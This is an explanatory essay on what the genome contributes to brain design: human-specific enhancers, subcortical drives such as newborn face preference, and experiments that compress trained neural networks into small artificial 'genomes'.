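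One of them, HARE5, increases the activity of a gene for a receptor of Wnt signals. In 2015 a team at Duke University compared mice carrying the human version of HARE5 with mice carrying the chimpanzee version. According to Duke Today (2015), brains with the human version were 12 percent larger in area. However, the team had not controlled where the added DNA was inserted in the mouse genome. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* points out that the insertion site could have affected the result.

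Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, repeated the test with a much better method, replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version at its normal place in the genome. Radial glia first made more copies of themselves and later produced more neurons. In the adult mice, the activity of different cortical regions was more independent. Using human and chimpanzee cells, the researchers traced the human enhancer's stronger activity to four changed DNA letters.

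This is probably the strongest study of an accelerated region so far, but the effect is small. In the first version of the manuscript, the cortex was about 6 percent larger, according to Nature's *Peer Review File* (2025). One referee called the change extremely mild, put it at 2 to 3 percent, and objected that the team had measured neurons as a share of all cells, which can rise because there are fewer cells of other kinds. Debra Silver, who led the work, described the changes as "subtle", according to SciTechDaily. ZME Science reported that when the study came out, nobody knew whether the mice were any cleverer.

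The human cortex is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If each genetic change enlarged the cortex by 6 percent and the effects multiplied, 19 changes would triple its size, since 1.06¹⁹ is about 3. Real effects may not multiply so neatly, but a modest number of small changes could be enough.

Silver's group has since tested another region, HAR1984. Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer* that chimpanzee organoids with the human version contained more progenitors and neurons, while human organoids with the chimpanzee version contained fewer. Mice with the human version had a thicker cortex with folds in places.

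Tan and colleagues did test behaviour, using mice that lacked a region called HAR123. These mice were less able to adapt when a task changed, so HAR123 is important for flexible thinking in mice. The region differs between humans and chimpanzees in 9 of its 442 DNA letters, but the experiment doesn't show that the nine human letters improved anything. The researchers compared the human and chimpanzee versions only in cells and embryos, where the differences were slight.

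### FOXP2 after the revision

FOXP2 used to be the best-known candidate for a gene that made humans different from other animals. In 2001 geneticists found a single changed DNA letter in it that explained why about half the members of a large British family had severe difficulty with speech. A year later, another team reported that the normal human protein differs from the chimpanzee version by two amino acids, and that the DNA around the gene showed signs of strong selection within the last 200,000 years. Many people concluded that FOXP2 had given modern humans language.

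Two discoveries weakened this account. Neanderthals had the same two changes, so the changes must be much older than 200,000 years. Then in 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and colleagues found no sign of recent selection in a larger and more diverse set of genomes. The original team had studied only 20 people, few of them African, and the apparent signal probably came from the make-up of that sample.

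FOXP2 still matters for speech, because people with a damaged copy have trouble speaking. But a gene can be necessary for normal speech without being what distinguishes humans from other species. Mice with the two human changes to FOXP2 make slightly different calls as pups and learn some tasks faster. These changes may have contributed to speech, perhaps along with many others. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (2025), for example, reports that one human-specific change in another protein also altered mouse calls.

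### Was human evolution too short to add much?

Bostrom thought that human evolution was too short to add much specific content to the cortex, and that changes to "just a few basic parameters" might explain the human advantage.

The complete ape genomes of 2025 do not necessarily count against him. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, found that 12.5 to 27.3 percent of an ape genome cannot be matched letter for letter with that of another ape species. *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced when considering human population* repeats the older figure that human and chimpanzee DNA are about 99 percent identical. Both figures are right, because the 99 percent covers only the DNA that researchers can line up unambiguously. The new range covers comparisons between several ape species, and much of the unmatched DNA is repetitive or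 hard for software to align.

The number of letters that differ between two genomes is a poor measure of new design. One duplication can add a million letters to a genome, but describing it takes only three positions, which are where the copied stretch starts, where it ends and where the copy goes. Specifying a position among 3 billion letters takes about 32 bits, so the whole description takes about 96. ARHGAP11B began with a duplication.

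Yoo and colleagues date the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. At the low estimate of three bits of selected information per twenty-year generation, six million years would add 900,000 bits, or about 110 kilobytes. MacKay's higher estimate would allow far more, so the short period does not prove Bostrom's point. Experiments are better evidence for it. Almost every human change that researchers have tested affects how many times and for how long cells divide, how fast neurons mature or how many synapses they form, and none appears to encode knowledge.

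Researchers may have found mostly this kind of change because they looked for it. Progenitors are fairly easy to count in an organoid, but an organoid would not show a change that directed one group of neurons to a new target or made human babies more interested in faces. Such a study might also miss the kind of change found in the singing mice of Central America, which take turns in rapid duets. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *What can singing mice say about human speech?* (2026) describes how a team compared their brains with those of ordinary laboratory mice. In the singing mice, roughly three times as many neurons linked the area that controls the mouth with two targets, the auditory cortex and a midbrain structure that controls calls. The team found no new brain regions or kinds of connection.

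This supports Bostrom's idea that a simple change can produce a complex new behaviour. But tripling two particular connections is much more specific than enlarging the whole cortex. A designer who had an ordinary mouse brain and knew only that singing mice differ in "a few parameters" would still have to find out which two of thousands of possible connections to change.

The evidence also supports "few" less well than the rest of Bostrom's phrase. Yoo and colleagues list 3,268 regions that changed especially fast on the human branch, although many may do nothing. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* compares organoids from gorillas, chimpanzees and humans and finds that many enhancers active in human basal radial glia are linked to the cells' shape. Hundreds of small adjustments may therefore have shaped the human cortex more than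 three powerful genes did.

The number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation either. A long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice as many as a person. Some people with inherited microcephaly have brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. They have intellectual disabilities, but many learn to speak. More cells, slower maturation and more synapses probably all contributed to human cognition, but no experiment has yet connected any of these with grammar, abstract reasoning or the urge to teach.

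### Why a list of genes is not a design

A designer who knew every genetic change that matters would still not know what to build, because a gene's effect depends on the cell it works in. The ARHGAP11B gene, for example, produced different kinds of progenitor in mice and ferrets. Genes can also act together, and Eşiyok and colleagues could not have found the joint effect of their two genes by studying either one alone.

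Timing matters just as much, and a list entry such as "HARE5: larger cortex" leaves it out. Human HARE5 made mouse stem cells multiply on the twelfth day of development and produce more neurons two days later. The receptor it controls was the same on both days, but the cells had changed by the second. This puzzled the referees, who asked the team to explain how one signal could first promote division and then promote the end of division.

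The sequence of a gene also gives little idea of what it does for the brain. ARHGAP11B makes a protein that works in the mitochondria and affects the folding of the cortex, which nobody would have guessed from its sequence. Researchers found this out when they put the gene into living cells and observed the effects over time.

Computer models can now replace a small part of that work. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts, among other things, how active its genes will be in a particular type of cell. It can do this only for cell types that researchers have already measured. It does not predict which cell types will arise, how they will move and divide, or what they will connect to. In 2022 researchers simulated a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes from one division to the next. By comparison, a developing cortex has billions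 of cells, each using many thousands of genes and responding to its neighbours.

No current model can compute the structure of a cortex from a genome. Brain organoids come closest, but they rely on stem cells to grow into tissue, a process that researchers can start and observe but can't yet write down as a set of rules.

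## Inborn drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem

Children everywhere look at faces, dislike bitter tastes and care what other people think of them. None of the human-specific genes that researchers have tested explains these preferences. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, proposes that they start in small, ancient structures beneath the cortex, and that much of the genome's most specific design goes into building those structures.

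### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter of an online series he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes asks whether each part of the brain is useful to the animal before that part has learned anything. The hippocampus isn't, because it can't recall a memory until it has stored one. He thinks the same is true of the whole cortex, the striatum, which helps select actions, and the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10 percent. Byrnes calls these parts the *learning subsystem*.

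Most of the rest is what he calls the *steering subsystem*. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, and the brainstem, which controls breathing and many reflexes. He thinks the genome specifies these circuits in detail and that they work from birth.

The learning subsystem also has inborn structure, including its learning rules and large-scale wiring. But Byrnes thinks the strengths of its connections start out more or less random, as in an untrained artificial network. The steering subsystem can change too, though usually in simpler ways. In rats, for example, a circuit in the hypothalamus increases the appetite for salt after repeated shortages.

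The steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem mainly by sending it reward signals. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's brainstem rewards gaining status, so similar learning rules produce very different animals. To send these signals, the steering subsystem needs senses of its own. It can't rely on the visual cortex, because no one can predict which neurons there will come to respond to a hawk. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and triggers escape directly.

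Byrnes's most specific evidence concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that seem to mix incoming signals in locally random combinations. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. If the combinations are random, their meaning differs from one animal to the next, so the brain can use them only through learning, not through an inborn circuit. This argument is good for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where only some areas have granule cells.

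Byrnes also cites reviews which conclude that the cortex controls little of a newborn's movement. In the 1990s, Jaak Panksepp and colleagues found that rats whose cortex they had removed soon after birth still play-fought. But much of the theory is hard to refute, because if a newborn can do something useful, the brainstem may be responsible, or the baby may have learned it in the womb. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many other facts the theory has helped him explain, which outsiders can't easily check.

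### Where the most varied neurons are

In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone similarly suggests that evolution put much of its complexity into *cost functions*, the measures of success or error that a learner tries to improve. Engineers usually pick a simple one, such as how well a network predicts the next word. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many, which apply to different areas and switch on at different ages.

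He cites recent atlases of the mouse brain as evidence. Researchers make these atlases by recording which genes are active in each of millions of cells, then grouping similar cells. One atlas from 2023 sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 groups. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compared the number of neurons in each region with the number of types. Doubling the neurons adds relatively few types in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, but more than doubles the number of types in the hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring pallidum.

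Marblestone's explanation is that inborn wiring requires neurons to recognise each other by their surface proteins, as they do in the fly's olfactory system, so each special connection needs its own cell types. A circuit that learns its contents can use many copies of the same few types.

Chen and Macosko agree with Byrnes, but he inspired their account and helped them while they wrote it, so their agreement isn't independent support for his theory. Their paper also hasn't passed peer review. The atlases are independent, and they suggest that the genome specifies a great many specialized circuits in these regions, but they don't show that most of those circuits steer learning. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence while breathing pauses, and a circuit that controls this need not guide learning in the cortex.

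Some of these cells do produce drives. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseated. In patients, electrodes in the midbrain or hypothalamus have caused sudden despair, shame or extreme generosity. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the steering subsystem as a fairly static set of rules from early in the history of our species, but Chen and Macosko point out that even the midbrain has gained new cell types in recent evolution.

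### From a newborn's glance to recognising faces

In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed how a simple inborn signal could produce a complex skill, recognising faces. In their account, a circuit beneath the cortex responds to anything laid out roughly like a face and turns the baby's eyes towards it. The baby therefore spends many hours looking at faces, and the cortex learns to recognise them. The genome has to specify only a crude detector, because the cortex can learn the details from the parents' faces.

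The first evidence came from Carolyn Goren and colleagues, who in 1975 tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow a scrambled face or a blank outline. Johnson, Morton and colleagues later got similar results in two maternity hospitals and found that the preference declined in the babies' second month.

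Other results are less clear. In 1999 a Canadian team found that newborns followed scrambled faces about as far as normal ones. In 2004 Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues found that newborns looked no longer at a real face than at a scrambled one with most of its features in the upper half. Newborns may therefore have an inborn preference for top-heavy patterns in general. That preference would still draw their attention to faces, because faces are the most common top-heavy patterns a baby sees up close.

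In 2017 Vincent Reid and colleagues shone three dots of light through the abdomens of pregnant women. The foetuses turned towards the dots 40 times when the dots were arranged like a face and 14 times when the pattern was upside down. Critics questioned the study's methods and statistics, but if the result is right, the preference doesn't depend on having seen a face.

Experiments on chicks are more convincing because researchers can keep the chicks in the dark until the test. Chicks with no visual experience prefer a stuffed hen to an artificial object. Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that the head and neck matter most, and that a stuffed polecat works about as well as a hen. Chicks with damage to the forebrain area they need for imprinting still prefer the hen, but can't learn to recognise a particular object. The inborn preference and the learning therefore depend on different parts of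 the brain, as Morton and Johnson's theory requires.

Movement attracts chicks too. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues showed inexperienced chicks a few moving dots. The chicks preferred dots that moved like the joints of a walking hen to dots that moved at random, but they liked dots that moved like a cat just as much. Three years later, Francesca Simion and colleagues found that two-day-old babies also looked longer at the walking-hen dots than at the random ones. The babies had presumably never seen a hen, so the preference must be a very general one for things that move like animals.

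It is less certain that the detector lies beneath the cortex. In 2024 Richard Krauzlis's group found that neurons in the superior colliculus, which helps direct the eyes, respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, and do so within 40 milliseconds. But the response almost disappeared when they switched off the relay that carries signals from the retina to the visual cortex. They tested adult monkeys, so a newborn's detector could still work without the cortex.

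After the newborn preference fades, genes continue to influence where children look. In 2017 John Constantino and colleagues measured how long toddlers looked at people's eyes in videos. The correlation was 0.91 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference to estimate heritability gives an impossible 112 percent, so part of the difference must come from chance, combinations of genetic variants or more similar treatment of identical twins. Genes probably still have a large effect on how long toddlers look at eyes.

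### How can genes reward something the brain has yet to learn?

A face detector can work directly on signals from the retina, but friendship, debt and death have no characteristic appearance, and a child learns about them only gradually. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants an artificial network to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't tell which units will represent a tree, so he can't attach the reward to them. Turner argues that the genome can similarly specify a detector for cute faces but not one for thoughts about family or status.

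Learned concepts might form in predictable places, where an inborn circuit could find them. Turner replies that blind people's brains develop very different functional areas, yet blind people still care about others. But blind people touching faces use roughly the same brain region as sighted people looking at faces, which weakens this reply. Turner later put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought at 3 percent, down from 8.

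Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict its own inborn reactions. In Marblestone's example, an inborn circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Other neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, which is important for fear, learn to predict the flinch from the activity in the cortex just before it. If the learned concept of a spider is often active at that moment, its connection to these neurons strengthens. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" activate the concept, which sets off the reaction.

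Suppose, as a simplification, that the prediction runs from 0 to 1 and that each flinch closes a fifth of the remaining gap:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.2 × (1 − old prediction).

Starting from 0, the prediction rises to 0.20 after one flinch, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten. The genome has to specify only the flinch, the predicting neurons and their learning rule, not where the concept of a spider is in the brain.

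Turner and Quintin Pope have a different answer, shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. After many such rewards, the person has habits of thought, or "shards", that favour friendship in the right circumstances, without needing an inborn signal for friendship itself.

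Like Byrnes's theory, *Shard Theory* describes inborn reward circuits beneath a randomly initialised cortex. The two theories differ mainly in how much these circuits contain. Pope and Turner derive most values from fairly simple rewards and a great deal of experience, whereas Byrnes thinks compassion, envy and the sense of fairness depend on specific inborn reactions. He hasn't identified the circuits behind these reactions, and in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he aims only to show what kind of thing to look for.

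*The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory from the standpoint of behaviour genetics. But people's values could be heritable even if shard theory is correct, because genes affect how strongly people respond to simple rewards. Vocabulary is also heritable, although people learn it.

Imprinting suggests another answer to Turner's problem. A chick's genome contains no description of its mother, but outside a laboratory the chick nearly always imprints on her. The human genome could similarly specify a brain that stores the faces a baby sees most and links them to reward. This would pick out the family fairly reliably without an inborn concept of family.

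### Core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that newborns have not only drives and learning rules but also *core knowledge*, a small set of inborn systems for representing objects, places, number, shapes, the actions of others and social partners. A drive could make a baby look at a ball, but the baby wouldn't know from the drive alone that the ball still exists behind a screen.

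The chicks had seen hidden objects teleport all their lives and still expected them to stay put, which is good evidence for Spelke's view. In 2009 Spelke, Véronique Izard and colleagues played sequences of 4 or 12 syllables to newborns about two days old. The babies looked longer at pictures with as many objects as there were syllables. They couldn't have matched sounds to pictures by appearance, so some sense of number seems to be present very early.

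Other claims about what babies know have not held up as well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues let babies choose between a puppet that had helped another climb a hill and one that had pushed it down. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with 567 babies, in a study published in 2025, only 49 percent chose the helper. Textbooks long reported that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but a 2016 study that followed 106 babies found no imitation. Byrnes notes that flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out their tongues.

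Core knowledge would refute Byrnes's theory only if it were in the cortex before any learning. The experiments on babies measure where the babies look, so they can't show what part of the brain is responsible. Wherever this knowledge is located, a designer who copied every drive but none of the knowledge might build a learner that attends to the right things but misinterprets them.

### Could simple objectives be enough?

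Other researchers think even Byrnes overestimates how much the genome must specify. In 2021 David Silver, Richard Sutton and colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* that a simple reward can produce perception, language and social intelligence if the environment is rich enough. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) takes a middle position. It argues that human values are mostly concepts learned through language and later tied to low-level rewards, but describes this account as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

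Language models support this side of the argument, since they learn much of English grammar just by predicting words. Artificial curiosity has done less well, since most of the curious agents in the virtual chamber failed to imprint. In a 2018 maze experiment, agents that sought out surprises also tended to get stuck watching a television that showed random pictures.

The recordings used to train networks already contain the effects of drives, so the networks' success doesn't show that drives are unnecessary. The boy with the head camera, for example, pointed it at whatever interested him. His parents talked to him partly because he looked at them and babbled. A machine that had to collect its own experience would need those drives, even though a network trained on the recordings doesn't.

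### Why drives are hard to copy

Most drives seem to depend on small groups of neurons. In 2011 researchers found that activating about 800 neurons in a mouse's hypothalamus made it eat voraciously within minutes. Finding 800 neurons among the 70 million in a mouse's brain is difficult, and knowing how hunger works doesn't reveal the circuit for loneliness, but understanding one area of the cortex should help a great deal with the others. Chen and Macosko call the steering subsystem "still largely unmapped", and Marblestone says that researchers can count its cell types but don't know how they are all connected or exactly what they do.

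A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code to describe, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. But nobody can read that code from DNA, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues that the genome isn't an algorithm. A designer would have to work out the rules by studying living brains or by trial and error.

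Trial and error would be slow because a drive's effects build up over years. A designer could check within minutes that a machine turns towards voices, but would have to wait much longer to learn whether this helps it to talk. Some human drives don't appear until puberty. Drives also interact. Twenty possible drives, each present or absent, give about a million (2²⁰) combinations. If a simulated childhood took one day, testing them all one after another would take almost 2,900 years. Testing each drive separately would take only 20 days, but would miss any that work only together, like the five surface proteins in the fly.

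Bostrom suggested that a single missing drive could explain why whales have no language. If so, a designer could copy the human cortex perfectly and still fail to reproduce human cognition, and examining the cortex would not reveal why.

Byrnes is more optimistic. He thinks a machine could become generally intelligent with only a few drives, perhaps curiosity and an attraction to human speech and activity. Because software can already detect speech, he thinks a competent researcher might get these drives right after a couple of tries, though he accepts that it could be very hard. As evidence that most social drives are unnecessary, he points to people who feel little sympathy or guilt but reason and plan well. But those people were interested in others as children and grew up among adults who talked to them, so their abilities don't show how far a learner with no social drives would get.

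## Compressing a trained network into a small artificial genome

Every way of finding inborn structure in a living brain is slow, whether researchers are looking for a connection, a gene's effect or a drive. A designer could instead train an artificial network until it performs well, then look for a much shorter set of instructions that would produce it. Zador and his colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York have tried this, building on his 2019 argument that animals inherit most of what they can do.

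### Zador's case for inherited behaviour

When Zador wrote, networks needed very many labelled examples to learn to recognise objects. One network that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than 10 million examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to hear as many answers. Many researchers, including LeCun, concluded that children must have a powerful learning rule that needs no labels.

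Zador thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because many animals have almost no time to learn by any rule. Spiders can hunt from the start, colts walk within hours, and squirrels leap between trees within months. He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and that this wiring also helps animals learn other things quickly.

His best example is burrowing, which *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an emergency exit, while closely related deer mice dig simpler ones. When deer mice raise oldfield pups from birth, the pups still dig burrows like those of their genetic parents, so they can't have learned the design from their foster parents.

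The early appearance of a behaviour is weaker evidence that it is inborn, because a colt spends about eleven months in the womb, where spontaneous activity could train its circuits. Lachi and colleagues mention an experiment that rules out such training for some simple behaviour in fish. Researchers blocked all neural activity during development, and the fish could swim and respond properly to what they saw as soon as the activity returned. The experiments with retinal waves suggest that mammals depend more on activity.

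To explain why evolution would favour inherited skills, Zador compares two imaginary species. Species X performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth. Species Y starts at 50 percent and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both reach the same adult level, X wins, because more of its young survive the first month and they breed sooner. Shuvaev and colleagues later put the idea into a formula:

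chance of surviving to the next day = chance of surviving to today × [1 − α(1 − c)],

where c is the share of situations that the animal handles correctly and α is the danger of a mistake. Suppose α is 0.1. A young animal that always gets 98 percent right has a 94 percent chance of surviving thirty days. One that improves steadily from 50 to 98 percent has a 45 percent chance.

Learning is worth this risk when the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where fruit grows locally. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that their formula doesn't explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long. Parental care may be part of the explanation, since preventing fatal mistakes lowers α and makes slow learning less dangerous.

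Zador suggests that "supervised learning", the usual name for training on labelled examples, could also be called "supervised evolution", because an artificial network's training has to do the work of both evolution and learning. If he is right, it is misleading to compare Llama 3's 11 trillion words only with the tens of millions that a child hears, because the child may have inherited some of what the model has to learn from text.

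Zador also expected the small size of the genome to be an advantage. Engineers often start a new network from one they have trained on a related task, copying most or all of its connections. An animal can pass on only what fits in its genome, and he suspects that rules compact enough to fit are also general enough to work in new situations. He argues that a bigger genome could have evolved, citing the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times as large as a human's. But a larger genome doesn't necessarily contain more useful information. Harmful mutations limit how much DNA can be functional, whatever the genome's total size, so the bottleneck may be unavoidable even if it is helpful.

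He thought that machines would also need something like a genome. Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome* applies his argument to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that once produced the claim that a glass of cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice would kill the drinker. Later language models rarely make such mistakes, and they improved through more training, not a genome. His argument therefore works better as an account of animals than as a prediction about machines.

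### How a small network specifies a large one

A compact wiring code must refer to many neurons at once. In *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings*, each neuron has a binary label. Five bits allow 32 labels, and four of them begin with 101 and four with 110. The rule "connect every 101 to every 110" makes 16 connections without listing them individually.

Shuvaev and colleagues also give each neuron a binary label, and they compare its bits to the presence or absence of particular molecules in the cell. They train a small network to serve as the genome instead of writing the rules themselves. This small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the large network.

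Their simplest large network recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 input units, one for each pixel, 800 units in the middle and 10 output units, one for each digit. It has 636,010 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them connection strengths. Each unit has a ten-bit label. In an input unit's label, five bits give the pixel's column and five give its row.

The small network takes the 20 bits of a pair, passes them through layers of 30 and 10 units, and outputs one strength. Each unit has an adjustable number for every input and one more for itself, which makes

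30 × 21 + 10 × 31 + 1 × 11 = 951 numbers.

The researchers use one such network for each of the two sets of connections. Another 71 numbers cover everything else, for a total of 1,973. The artificial genome is therefore about 322 times smaller than the network it specifies (636,010 ÷ 1,973).

The training alternates between the two networks:

1. Give the large network random connection strengths and train it on 10,000 images.
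2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting strengths from the labels.
3. Replace all the strengths in the large network with the small network's output.
4. Train the large network again from there, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The small network can't memorise 636,010 numbers, so in step 3 the large network loses whatever doesn't fit a pattern the small one can express. Over many rounds, training moves towards solutions that both work well and have a short description.

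Shuvaev and colleagues express this double aim as a quantity to make as small as possible:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G).

G is the artificial genome, and E₀(G) is the error of the large network it builds, before any further training. H(G) is the amount of information in the genome, approximated by counting its adjustable numbers. The factor γ sets how heavily that information is penalized.

Suppose J adds one point for each percentage point of error and one point for every 100 numbers in the genome, so a lower J is better. The genome with 1,973 numbers produces a network with 6 percent error, so J is 6 + 19.7 = 25.7. A smaller genome with 613 numbers gives 21 percent error, so J is 21 + 6.1 = 27.1, and the larger genome is better. If the penalty for size doubles, J is 45.5 for the larger genome and 33.3 for the smaller one, so the smaller one is better. In practice, the researchers chose the size in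 advance and reduced only the error.

### What the large networks could do at birth

The table gives accuracy on images that the researchers had kept out of the training. Random guessing would score 10 percent on either task.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy when the genome has just built the network | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
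| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The researchers shuffled the connection strengths that the genome had produced for the digit network. The network's accuracy fell to chance, although it then learned much faster. Strengths of roughly the right sizes thus help a network learn, but its ability before training depends on which connection gets which strength.

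The method also worked for two video games, BeamRider and Space Invaders. In BeamRider, where the player shoots down enemy ships, a network compressed 492-fold played almost as well on its first attempt as a trained one, and scores stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression. Ordinary training only doubled the initial score, though, which makes the result less impressive because the genome had less skill to preserve.

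The researchers then tried a simulated cheetah that earns reward for running forward. Without compression, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. With a genome 4.9 times smaller than its network, it ran normally from the first attempt. Shuvaev and colleagues think compression discourages such odd solutions. However, the cheetah's network had only 6,092 adjustable numbers, and the learning curves come from just four training runs.

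### What carried over to new tasks

The genome from the digit network did not help with another task, as it should have if the bottleneck keeps mainly general rules. The researchers used it to set the initial connections of a network that had to recognise clothing in images of the same size. That network learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

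A genome compressed from a network trained on photographs was more useful. A network that started with random connections needed about 20 passes through a set of house-number images to learn them. Starting with a copy of every connection from the photograph-trained network reduced this to one pass. Building those connections from the genome worked just as well, although the genome was 92 times smaller than the full set of connections.

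The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple features. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, a network given the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes, while one given an exact copy took 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, because those layers had specialised in the photographs. The early stages of vision also vary less between animal species than the later ones, so evolution may have found similarly general rules for them.

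The simulated cheetah gave similar results. When the researchers increased gravity by half, neither network could make it run well at first. The compressed network recovered much faster, because the uncompressed one had to unlearn its tumbling and sliding.

On the original photographs, however, compression did not make learning faster. A network that began at 76 percent improved at about the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached 76 percent. This limits how far the method solves Bostrom's problem, because he wanted an initial structure from which a machine could learn as a child does. But E₀ measures only performance at birth, so the training did not select for genomes that make learning faster.

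### Training the wiring rules directly

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used a different code, closer to the way surface proteins match neurons in the fly. Each neuron has a certain amount of each gene's product, and a table specifies how strongly each pair of products attracts or repels. The connection strengths are

W = X O Xᵀ,

where X lists the amounts in each neuron and O is the table. (Xᵀ is the same kind of list with its rows and columns swapped.) For example, suppose the first neuron has 1 unit of product A and 0.5 of product B, and the second has 2 units of B. If A attracts B with strength 0.8 and B repels B with strength 0.2, the connection is 1 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.4.

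They also trained the code differently. For each batch of images, they built the large network, calculated how X and O should change to reduce its error, and discarded the network. Nothing the large network learned directly went back into the genome.

In one version, they placed the neurons on a grid and let each gene's product spread out from a centre, as chemical gradients do in an embryo. Each gene needs only three numbers per layer, two for the position of the centre and one for the spread. With G genes and L layers, the genome has G × (G + 3L) numbers, however many neurons the network has. For ten genes and two layers, that is 10 × 16 = 160 numbers.

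A genome of about that size built a digit network with more than 80 percent accuracy. The network had about 622,000 connections, so the compression was roughly 4,000-fold, compared with the 1,038-fold compression at which Shuvaev and colleagues got 79 percent. But Barabási and colleagues got the same accuracy with about the same number of parameters for a simpler network, which connects the pixels directly to the ten outputs. That network has only 7,840 connections, so the compression was only about 50-fold. The compression ratio therefore depends heavily on how oversized the network was to begin with.

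The same is true of the 322-fold result. After ordinary training, the simple network gets 93 percent of the digits right, close to the compressed network's 94 percent. The artificial genome is only about four times smaller than this simple network.

Barabási and colleagues also tested a code that wasn't based on biology, which combined a fixed table of random numbers with a small trained table. For the larger digit network, it did about as well as gene-like rules of the same size. The gene-like rules did better only for the simple network, and only when the code was very small. So the success of a gene-like code on digits is weak evidence that the brain's wiring rules are especially good for computation.

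Their best network classified only 52.5 percent of photographs correctly. An ordinary network with the same design and as many adjustable numbers got 50.6 percent, so the older design probably explains much of the gap between their result and the 76 percent that Shuvaev and colleagues reached.

They also tested learning, which the other method had not improved. They trained the wiring rules so that the resulting network would do well after a little practice. The network was shown one example each of five handwritten characters from alphabets such as Greek or Hebrew, made two adjustments, and then had to recognise new examples. With a genome compressed tenfold, it got 90.5 percent right, compared with 89.5 percent for an uncompressed network trained the same way. With 1,000-fold compression, it still got 83.2 percent.

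A small genome can therefore specify a network that learns quickly, provided the training rewards quick learning. Most of that ability came from the training method, since the uncompressed network was almost as good. The compressed networks' one advantage was that their accuracy didn't decline when training went on too long.

### Compression needs something to compress

Both methods shrink inborn structure without making it much easier to find. For the digits, Shuvaev and colleagues used 5 million image presentations over 500 rounds, about four times as many presentations as ordinary training needed to reach 98 percent accuracy. For the photographs, they went through the whole training set 5,000 times. Barabási and colleagues' method needed much less computation, taking 97 seconds compared with 89 for ordinary training, but it needed the same labelled images.

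The artificial genome for the photograph network depended heavily on ordinary training. Genomes that started at random built networks so bad that training couldn't improve them, so the researchers phased the genome in. In round n, the share of each connection strength that came directly from the trained network was e^(−n/20), which is 95 percent in the first round, 37 percent in the twentieth and less than 1 percent by the hundredth. The genome therefore formed around a solution that ordinary training had already begun to find.

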